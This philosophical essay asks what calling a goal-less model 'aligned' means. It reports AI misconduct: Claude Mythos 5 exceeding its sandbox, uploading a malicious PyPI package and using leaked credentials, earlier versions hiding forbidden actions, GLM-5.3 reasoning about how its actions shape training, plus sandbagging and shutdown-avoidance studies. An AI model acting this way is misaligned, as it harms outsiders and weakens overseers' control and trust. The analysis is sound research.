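An engineer who calls Model C aligned may know that this pharmacy model has no goals. She may be talking about its behaviour, its training, the character it plays in conversation, or the agents that people could build on it. Her claim could then be true regardless of what "aligned" presupposes when people use it to talk about goals.

People often get a truth across with words that don't express it. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, Yablo discusses Keith Donnellan's example of someone who says "the man drinking a martini is a philosopher" about a man who is actually drinking mineral water. Her listeners know which man she means, so if he is a philosopher, they have learned something true about him, but nobody concludes that "martini" can mean mineral water.

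Similarly, a pharmacist who checks a week of C's replies and says "C is aligned" may mean that the replies were good, and he may be right. But the sentence itself has that meaning only if people regularly use "aligned" for good replies and expect to be understood.

### Three published concepts

Jha and colleagues sort the uses of "AI alignment" in research into three main concepts:

- **Task Reliability.** An AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. It is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible in at least one respect.
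- **Social Judiciousness.** An AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people use it, create, prolong or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- **Takeover Avoidance.** An AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

| Concept | Words it defines | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | "Aligned" and "misaligned" | Aligned if it does what the staff want, but misaligned insofar as its answers could be better |
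| Social Judiciousness | Only "misaligned" | Not misaligned, unless its replies feed some harmful trend |
| Takeover Avoidance | Only "misaligned" | Not misaligned, because it optimises for nothing |

Of the three, only Task Reliability lets us call C aligned without a further premise. For the other two, we would have to add to their definitions the premise that whatever isn't misaligned is aligned. With that premise, a rock would count as aligned under Takeover Avoidance.

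Task Reliability has a different drawback. It counts incompetence as misalignment, so Christiano's assistant, who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, would be misaligned.

Jha and colleagues also describe Preference Alignment, a stand-in that researchers worried about takeover can use when studying present systems. On this definition, a system is aligned if it has preference-like states and those preferences are desirable by some standard. Calling a system aligned in this sense asserts that it has preferences, so "C is aligned" is plainly false.

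A system can be aligned under one of these concepts and misaligned under another. A program that recommends videos may maximise clicks, as its designers intended, while making people more addicted or polarised. Two reviewers who give opposite verdicts on it may not be contradicting each other. The same goes for C if one reviewer means Task Reliability and the other means Preference Alignment.

### Behaviour

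On the behaviour reading, "C is aligned" means "C does what the people who use it and run it want". Tests and records of C's replies would support this claim, and we would not need to discover anything about goals.

Jha and colleagues take a clear example of this usage from the paper that introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The paper notes that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and continues, "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users." It thus restates a claim about outputs as a claim about alignment, without any step about goals.

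The behaviour reading has its own problem with vacuous truth. In a footnote, Jha and colleagues write the requirement as ∀a(Da → Wa), which means that every act the model performs is one we want it to perform. A program that never answers anybody satisfies this, because it performs no acts. The pharmacy also needs something like the converse, that the model performs the acts we want from it.

Behaviour also has to be distinguished from its consequences. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called this aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a standard based on consequences would make the same act misaligned in retrospect. Großmann recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance.

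The Satan Reverser thought experiment is a harder case. Suppose a program creates a copy of Satan, extracts his preferences, and ranks possible sentences by how much he would like them. It picks its output at random from near the bottom of the ranking, between the second and fifth percentiles, and then destroys the copy. Suppose also that people want what Satan hates.

The behaviour reading counts both C and the Satan Reverser as aligned because both behave well, even though C contains no goals and the Reverser contains about the worst goals imaginable. Anyone who hesitates to call the Reverser aligned probably means more by the word than good behaviour.

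If the program extracts Satan's preferences by asking him, he might guess what the ranking is for and put his favourite sentences near the bottom. The program would then do what he wants. A behaviour reading that includes propensities (what a system would do in other circumstances) can count this program as misaligned even before Satan guesses the purpose of the ranking.

But suppose that the program reads Satan's preferences directly, that he cannot mislead it, and that no input would ever make it misbehave. The program is then not misaligned on any version of the behaviour reading, and that verdict is defensible. Many smoke detectors contain a little radioactive material and are still safe to have in a bedroom. Perhaps "aligned" is true of the whole program and false of the copy inside it. The whole program only ranks and samples, so it may have no goals. Someone who rejects this answer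 has to explain why an evil part matters if it can never affect anyone.

### Training

"Aligned" can also be part of a verb. "The wheels have been aligned" reports something a mechanic did. Similarly, "C is aligned" could mean "C's developers have given it alignment training", which is training intended to make it do what people want. The developers' records would be enough to establish this.

But alignment training can fail or only partly succeed. A doctor can treat a patient without curing them, and "aligned" seems more like "cured" than "treated".

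An experiment Anthropic reported in September 2026 shows the difference. Researchers took a half-trained version of Claude Mythos 5 and trained a branch of it with a wider range of alignment exercises. In one kind of exercise, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model gets a reward only for accepting this. The researchers then tested how far the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, on a scale from 1 (most aligned) to 10 (least aligned). The half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the branch 2.8, and the finished model 4.1.

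The branch had received alignment training, so it was aligned if "aligned" only means having had that training. But the researchers evidently thought this left open how aligned it was, since they went on to measure that.

The training reading also fails for programs that nobody trained. A programmer could write a few lines of code that recite the pharmacy's opening hours. People who call C aligned because it recites the hours correctly should call this program aligned too.

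### The character

A chatbot usually speaks as a character, typically a helpful assistant. Perhaps "C is aligned" means "the character that C plays wants what people want". Sherlock Holmes wants to catch criminals, although he doesn't exist and the books about him have no goals. In the same sense, C's character could have good goals even if C has none.

Researchers could support this claim by checking that the character's values stay the same across many conversations, including long and hostile ones. But they may find more than one character. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment is coherent if the assistant is "well described" as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent. It is context-dependent if the assistant is better described as several sub-agents that different situations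 bring out, at least one of them misaligned. An assistant with context-dependent misalignment may be "genuinely safe and aligned" in other situations.

If C usually plays a kind pharmacist but plays a swindler when customers mention insurance, "the character that C plays" doesn't pick out one character, so the claim fails. A character may also change during development. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the persona developers select early in training may not be stable under later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results.

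Other counterexamples are clearer. If a novelist asks a model to write a murderer's lines, the character has terrible goals, but nobody would call the model misaligned for writing them well. C might also play a pharmacist who cares deeply about every customer but gives them the wrong doses. The character would be aligned, but few people would call C aligned.

In an online post about language models as simulators, Gillen says that a true simulation of a person, one that reproduced how their mind works, would be aligned because it would have that person's goals. This presumably assumes that the person is decent. But such a simulator would have goals, so calling it aligned would be an ordinary claim about them. Gillen adds that developers aren't building current language models this way.

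### Agents built on the model

Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. So "C is aligned" might be a prediction that agents built on C would do what people want. A stronger version is that nobody could build a misaligned agent on C. One could support either claim by building many agents, including some with malicious instructions, and watching what they do.

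The stronger version is too strict. Suppose a swindler writes a short program that has C describe the same medicine at different prices and keeps whichever price brings in the most money. The combined system pursues profit, but C only writes the descriptions, so it would be a mistake to call C misaligned on that basis.

Under a weaker version, C is aligned if people can easily build good agents on it. This is too lenient, because building harmful agents on C may be just as easy.

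People don't seem to treat an agent's conduct under every instruction as decisive. The testing company Andon Labs told an early version of Mythos Preview to maximise profits in a simulated business competition. Anthropic reported that this version was substantially more aggressive than two earlier Claude models, but still called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model.

Großmann also argues that alignment doesn't generally carry over from parts to wholes. Aligned systems can cause harm as a group, for instance by competing. If ten agents built on C bid against each other for a scarce medicine and drive up its price, it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with C.

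### What the sentence still says

Each of these readings changes what "C is aligned" is about. Yablo keeps the sentence's ordinary meaning and asks what content it still has when its presupposition fails.

Suppose an inscription on a bedpost reads "The pope slept here." It dates from a time when there were two rival popes, and both slept in the bed. The sentence presupposes that there was only one pope, but it still strikes us as true. Yablo explains this by distinguishing what a sentence means from what it says. A sentence says whatever we have to add to its presupposition to get the whole sentence, much as we might supply a missing premise in an argument. This one says roughly that some pope slept in the bed and that every pope did.

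The addition has to be independent of the presupposition. If the addition is false, the reason must be one that could hold even if the presupposition were true, and if the addition is true, the reason must be one that could hold even if the presupposition were false.

"The King of France is sitting in this chair" is false because it implies that there is a French king in the chair, and the chair is empty. The chair could be empty even if France had a king.

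"The King of France is bald", by contrast, makes no claim on Yablo's account. "France has a bald king" is false because France has no king, but that reason couldn't hold if France had one, so it doesn't count. What remains of the sentence is "any French kings are bald", and what remains of its negation is "any French kings are not bald". Both are true because there are no French kings. Yablo holds that a sentence makes no claim if it and its negation can both come out true in this way.

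On the goal-based reading, "C is aligned" works like the sentence about baldness. "C has goals that match ours" is false only because C has no goals, so we have to set it aside, which leaves "any goals C has match ours". In the simple case where a model's goals either all match ours or all conflict with them, "C isn't aligned" leaves "any goals C has conflict with ours". Both remaining statements are true because C has no goals, so neither "C is aligned" nor "C isn't aligned" makes a claim.

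On Christiano's definition, "C is aligned" doesn't imply that C behaves well, because an aligned assistant can still make mistakes. If it did imply this, what it implied could still be true when C has no goals.

Yablo rejects the simpler idea of asking what would be true if the presupposition held. An atheist might accept "if God exists, he is doing a good job of hiding it", but wouldn't accept "God is doing a good job of hiding his existence". Similarly, researchers who have searched C thoroughly might accept "if C has goals, it is hiding them well", but wouldn't conclude that C is hiding its goals well.

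**Goals as a useful fiction.** Yablo thinks sentences about numbers do better. In an example from John Burgess and Gideon Rosen, someone sees one cat in the yard on the first day and two on the second, and predicts that on every day n the number of cats will be n. The prediction presupposes that numbers exist, but it also implies things about cats that don't depend on whether they do, for example that there will be three cats on the third day. A person who doesn't believe in numbers can agree with everything the prediction implies about cats.

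A fictionalist about goals would say that people talk as if models had goals because this is a convenient way to describe behaviour. "C is aligned" would then mean that C behaves as if it had goals that match ours.

But a model's goals seem more like a French king than like numbers. Yablo sets numbers aside because they wouldn't be an independent source of information about anything that interests us. A French king would be, since we would have to look at his head to find out whether he was bald. Likewise, if we learn that Model B wants to sell the most expensive product, we can predict things about it that we couldn't learn from its replies on a quiet day.

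The fiction is also a poor guide to C's behavior, because C won't look for another shop when a medicine is out of stock. C behaves as if it had good goals only when it just has to answer simple questions.

**Describing usage and changing it.** Philosophers call fictionalism "hermeneutic" if it is a theory of what people already mean and "revolutionary" if it is a proposal about how they should speak. The same distinction applies to all the readings here. The quotation about InstructGPT is evidence that some people already use "aligned" for behaviour, but not that doing so is a good idea.

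Jha and colleagues propose that researchers use qualified terms such as "Preference Alignment". They point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the concepts these terms name. An auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the main concern was whether it could copy itself, or the other way round.

Changing how people speak wouldn't change what they meant before. If a developer certified last year that C's goals were good, adopting a behavioural definition today won't make that certificate true.

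### Two tests for a disguised claim

To check whether someone who calls a model aligned is talking about something other than its goals, we can tell them that it has none and see whether they withdraw the claim. They probably would if they had meant its goals. The test works best if we know what they meant before we challenged them, because people sometimes retreat to a safer claim and say they meant it all along.

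We can also look at the evidence the speaker offers. Citing tests of a model's answers suggests that they mean its behaviour, since those tests measure behaviour directly and goals only indirectly. But someone who means the model's goals may have no better evidence than behaviour, so this is a weaker guide to what the speaker means than their judgement of two cases in which a model does the same thing for different reasons. If they call it misaligned in only one of those cases, they aren't talking about outward behaviour alone.

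### "The best-aligned model"

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report published in April 2026, Anthropic described the model as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" by nearly every measure it had. In the next sentence, Anthropic says it believes the model has no "significant coherent misaligned goals" and that the model's character closely follows the company's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. Anthropic mentions goals and character separately, which suggests that "best-aligned" is mainly about something else.

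The withdrawal test supports this reading. If Anthropic learned that Mythos Preview had no goals, the model's test results would still hold. People who tried to misuse it would still have succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception would still have fallen by more than half. Even the sentence about goals would still be true, because a model without goals has no misaligned ones.

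The evidence in the system card is more mixed, because most of the tests examined behaviour but researchers also looked inside the model. When earlier versions tried to cover up forbidden actions, the researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, and concluded that those versions were aware of deceiving people. Somebody who cared only about behaviour wouldn't need this evidence, though it could help them predict what the model would do in other situations.

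Anthropic explicitly gives "reckless" a behavioural meaning. In a footnote, it says the word describes cases where the model appears to ignore safety constraints, and generally isn't meant to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. The footnote doesn't extend this to "aligned". Elsewhere, Anthropic says that models can act on "misaligned intentions" because they dangerously misunderstand what users ask for. Christiano would call a misunderstanding a mistake rather than misalignment, so Anthropic isn't following his definition either.

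In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wouldn't call the model "even slightly 'aligned'". Soares objected that the frequent praise for the model's alignment implied that alignment is about superficial behaviour. Soares thought the model's strange actions were glimpses of internal machinery that nobody understands, and that training had removed the warning signs without fixing their cause.

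Soares and Anthropic could both be right if they mean different things by "aligned". But Drake Thomas, who worked on the system card at Anthropic, replied that at least part of the disagreement was about substance, not communication. Soares had suggested a disclaimer saying that nobody knows what goes on inside the model, that its complex internals govern its behaviour in ways nobody understands, and that modest changes in its situation could plausibly change its behaviour radically. Thomas put his agreement with these points at 50, 75 and 40 per cent respectively. The last point is about what the model would do in new circumstances, so people can disagree about it even if they all use "aligned" to describe propensities.

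The alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that Anthropic could truthfully have claimed "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks". He compared the model to a brilliant candidate for the imperial Chinese civil service, who will write excellent essays on Confucian ethics because he can predict what the examiners want to read. Yudkowsky's wording is safer than "best-aligned" but narrower than what Anthropic meant, since Anthropic relied on the model's everyday use inside the company as well as on tests. Anthropic was more careful in its June system card for Mythos 5, where it wrote that the model was roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 "in tests of its behavior".

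### "Misaligned" conduct in the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's database.

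Anthropic called the models' actions "misaligned", although it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. The behaviour reading easily explains this, because nobody wanted Mythos 5 to upload the package. A defender of the goal-based reading has to describe the goal more precisely. People wanted the model to find the secret, but not regardless of harm to outsiders, so a goal of finding it regardless didn't match what they wanted.

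The change in Anthropic's assessment counts against a purely behavioural reading. In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It attributed the incidents instead to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. Anthropic had changed its explanation of the original incidents, although the actions in them were the same.

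Reading the claim as one about propensities can explain the change. If Mythos 5 had uploaded the package only because it reasonably believed the internet was simulated, it should have stopped when the evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the incident and letting the model continue from there. When the model saw stronger signs of a real network just as it was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, as it had before.

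Only an unambiguous message that it was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

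Anthropic also wrote that its checks before release had given no warning that misalignment of this severity "was present". Misalignment can be present before it shows if it is a propensity, but not if it consists only of what the model has done so far.

If Anthropic learned that Mythos 5 had no goals, it could keep the word "misaligned", but it would have to reword its definition of recklessness, which mentions a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The assessment acknowledges that such descriptions are hard to get right. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

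Still, Mythos 5 is a poor substitute for Model C, because C never adjusts its behaviour to get around obstacles as Mythos 5 does. When Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, it tried one provider after another, then looked for a phone number, tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, and finally found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Anthropic's use of "misaligned" shows that people apply the word to the propensities of systems that at least appear to pursue a task. But the remark about InstructGPT's predecessors is better evidence of how people would describe a system that doesn't.

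## Whether present models lack goals

Model C, the pharmacy model with no goals, is imaginary. Claude Mythos 5, which kept working around obstacles, doesn't resemble it. But many models don't act so purposefully, and people who doubt that a model has goals may be thinking of different situations.

### Four situations

| Situation | Example | What to say about "this model is aligned", on the goal-based reading |
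|---|---|---|
| The model has no goals | It only recites opening hours | False, vacuously true or neither, as with C |
| It has several goals, which conflict or shift with the prompt | It helps customers, but overcharges them if the prompt mentions sales targets | "Partly", or "with this prompt but not with that one" |
| There is no fact of the matter | Its behaviour is a borderline case of pursuing anything | Neither true nor false, or true or false in a way nobody could discover |
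| It has goals that we can't detect | It has a goal that no test has revealed | True or false, but we don't know which |

In the second situation, people will probably hesitate over the claim, as they do when half the triangles are to the left of the square. But the model has goals, so calling it "aligned" doesn't presuppose anything false.

The third situation could produce a truth-value gap even for a follower of Russell, who thinks "C is aligned" is false. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a system has any goals, and its only candidate goal is a good one. Then "it has goals, and they all match ours" is true if we count the candidate as a goal and false if we don't, so a supervaluationist will say that the sentence is neither true nor false. This gap comes from the vagueness of "goal" and would arise even if "aligned" presupposed nothing.

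An evaluator whose tests find no goals may be unable to tell the fourth situation from the first. The fourth is much more dangerous, and in it "this model is aligned" is either true or false, even though the evaluator doesn't know which.

### An agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of goals in both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes. The model received the whole maze as text, with the walls, its position and a goal square marked, and chose one step at a time.

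The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open to densely walled. For each of 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

The main measure was the share of optimal steps, meaning steps on a shortest route to the goal. This share was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. It fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest.

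A model that has only a habit, such as drifting to the right, should do worse if someone rotates the maze. The researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The model was adjusting its route to reach the goal square, which is what the thin sense of "goal" requires.

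In another maze, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

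The model may have had a second goal of collecting keys, but it could be drawn to keys without having that goal. A better test would be to wall off the key and see whether the model goes around the wall to get it.

The researchers also trained probes, small programs that extract information from a model's internal activity. The best probe for the maze layout identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It located the goal and the model's own position only roughly, but its best estimates were off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest mazes.

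A model that steps the wrong way may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with a mistaken map of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map the probe decoded. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to poor maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A wrong step can fit a wrong map by chance, especially on an open map, where two of the four possible steps are often equally good. Averaged over the maze sizes, the model's steps also fitted the real maze (about 87%) better than the decoded one (82.5%).

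A second kind of probe was meant to read the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the best of these probes predicted its next step 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for the first five steps together was only 7.3%, but guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time.

It is unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. When the researchers altered its internal activity as if the goal or the model had moved, its choices changed only when they altered every layer, or stage of computation, at once. Altering single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

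The study covers one model and one simple kind of task. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, the model retraced its steps and ran into walls, and even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly. The goal also came from the prompt. The results are good evidence that a language model can pursue a goal somebody gives it, but much weaker evidence on whether it has goals of its own.

### Effort, preferences and mistakes

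A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the abilities they have:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after taking as many imprecise measurements of the blocks as it liked. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

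The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not get a full score on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

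The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model. But a high score doesn't show that a system has a goal. C would get a full score for reciting the opening hours, because it uses all of its modest ability to do so. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goals either. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goals in their prompts, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which would compete with careful measuring.

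Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models what they preferred apart from any assigned task. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time, and the researchers varied which came first.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin-toss answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

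Consistent preferences are some evidence against the view that models only repeat scattered opinions from their training data. However, the researchers relied mainly on models' stated preferences, and a ranking isn't a goal. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would rank outcomes without any cycles, but it wouldn't do anything to bring them about.

Models' mistakes are less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

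error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as incoherent or became slightly more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target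 sooner than they learned to head for it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like an industrial accident than by consistently pursuing a bad goal. Their results count against the idea that most errors come from a stable bad goal. But someone can have a good goal and pursue it erratically, so incoherent errors don't show that a model has no goals. Coherent errors don't show that it has goals either, since the faulty calculator that always displays ten times the correct dose has an error-incoherence of 0.

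The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified targets. They would expect bias to dominate as models improved if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training.

### Goals that nobody assigned

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, report signs of a concern that no prompt had mentioned. While reading records of standard tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its present actions as training data, so a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. The model sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do.

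The researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training or future models. If the written reasoning is a fairly accurate account of why the model acts as it does, GLM-5.3 sometimes acts to preserve its own goals, which means it has goals.

GLM-5.3 seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. If it was right, this would count in favour of calling it aligned on the goal-based reading. But a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training was over. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from a habit of working out what training would reward. If so, the model's underlying goal might be reward, and its talk of protecting good goals a by-product.

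It is hard to choose between such explanations, because behaviour depends on what a system believes about its situation as well as on its goals. OpenAI describes a model that correctly works out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction. The model might comply with a dangerous request to get the reward, and an observer might think it wanted to do harm. After long training to improve a model's abilities, OpenAI's researchers sometimes found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested at all. Goals that we can't detect are therefore a realistic possibility.

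*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a case for caution about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

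Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes results in language that implies beliefs and desires. For example, in one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that the models could strategically underperform, but the result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions.

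In other experiments, a prompt gives a model one goal and then hints at another. If the prompt tells the model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down, researchers may describe its wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

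They also compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants. This is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from a single role. But actors do have wishes of their own, and the comparison doesn't settle whether models do.

These criticisms apply unevenly to the later evidence. Højmark and Newman didn't prompt GLM-5.3's reasoning, so they avoided the mistake of Nim's trainers. But they described something that happened only occasionally in the records they read, which is close to an anecdote. The maze study has control conditions and precise measures, but it concerns a goal that the researchers assigned. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models may scheme, and their objections are reasons to suspend judgement about hidden goals rather than to conclude that there are none.

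Experts' worries about AI are a poor guide to whether present models have goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as more than a million deaths, at 21.5% over five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices.

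That category includes harm from malicious people and technical failures as well as from misaligned systems, so an expert who thought every present model was like C could still give the category a high rating.

### Whether models want anything

People usually talk for a reason. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that someone who asks a question is usually curious about something and thinks the other person might be able to answer. Sceptics hold that a language model has no such reasons and only produces likely continuations of a text.

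Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "I want to help" hasn't even claimed to want anything. But a system can lack the intentions needed to mean something by a word and still steer towards an outcome, as a thermostat and the agent in the maze do.

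Defenders of a thin notion can therefore accept much of what sceptics say. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward considers this equivalent to the extent to which the system adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. This requires more than a thermostat can do, but it doesn't require an inner feeling of wanting. Ward found the evidence about language models inconclusive, partly because irrelevant features of a prompt can change their behaviour.

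Other philosophers think that even desire, which Section 1 treated as a strict notion, requires less than people suppose. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that on this view very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the view to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

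If interpretationism is right, a model that satisfies a demanding version of the thin notion may also have desires, and the dispute between thin and strict notions matters much less. But interpretationism also makes the third situation more likely. Suppose "it wants to help customers" and "it wants to please customers" make equally good sense of everything a model would do. An interpretationist can't appeal to a hidden fact to decide between them. If only the first goal matches what people want, there may be no fact of the matter about whether the model is aligned.

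Representationalists, by contrast, think that having a desire depends on what is represented inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. Representation alone would not be enough for desire, since a map of the pharmacy's shelves represents where the medicines are but has no desires.

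Researchers also disagree about whether internal or behavioural evidence should come first. David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", a programme for describing what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Arghal and colleagues present their probes as work of this kind, and think behaviour alone can't establish what an agent's goals are. Friedman and Duede (2026) respond to this kind of programme in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle such questions and should be grounded in behaviour.

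The maze study gives each side some support. The probes suggested an explanation for the model's mistakes that couldn't be found from its behaviour alone, but editing what the probes had read failed to change that behaviour in most attempts.

### Which system is "this model"?

"This model" can refer to a trained network, a chat assistant, or an agent that combines a network with instructions and tools. These may differ in whether they have goals.

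Developers first train a network to predict the next fragment of text. Hägele and colleagues say that language models at this stage are "not optimizers" and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. A network with only this first training is therefore the most plausible real example of a model without goals. But a thin goal requires only a tendency to bring something about, so a system can have one without being a full optimiser.

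Developers then usually use rewards to train the network to behave as a helpful assistant. Ward says this arguably makes its behaviour more coherently goal-directed. In a 2023 study cited by Everitt and colleagues, Hong, Levine and Dragan found that language models didn't pursue any aim of their own over several turns of a conversation. That result is old, but an assistant that answers one question at a time still has little opportunity to show that it would work round an obstacle.

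The model has that opportunity once software lets it act, see what happened and act again. The agent in the maze fetched a key to get past a door, and Mythos 5 found an email service that PyPI hadn't blocked.

| What "this model" refers to | Most likely situation | "This model is aligned", on the goal-based reading |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained only to predict text | No goals, or no fact of the matter | The puzzle about C arises |
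| A chat assistant | Goals that shift with the prompt, or that we can't detect | Often "partly" or "we don't know" |
| An agent working on a task | At least one thin goal | True or false, depending on its goals |

Current models could still have goals even though, as Summerfield and colleagues observe, they do nothing until somebody gives them an input. A sleeping person can still want a promotion. A better test is whether any goal persists when the prompt changes. The maze agent had no goal of reaching a particular square until the researchers described the maze. GLM-5.3's apparent concern for its future training is a better candidate for a persistent goal, because it appeared in scenarios that hadn't mentioned training.

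Suppose the pharmacy builds an agent on a network and instructs it to get customers their medicines. A new owner then changes the instruction to "sell the most expensive product". If the agent pursues whatever goal its instructions give it, "this model is aligned" may go from true to false of the agent, although nobody has altered the network. The network's supplier therefore can't show that the network is aligned by pointing to the agent under its first instruction. The supplier would have to say which goals, if any, the network has under every instruction, or which goals the network will refuse to take on.
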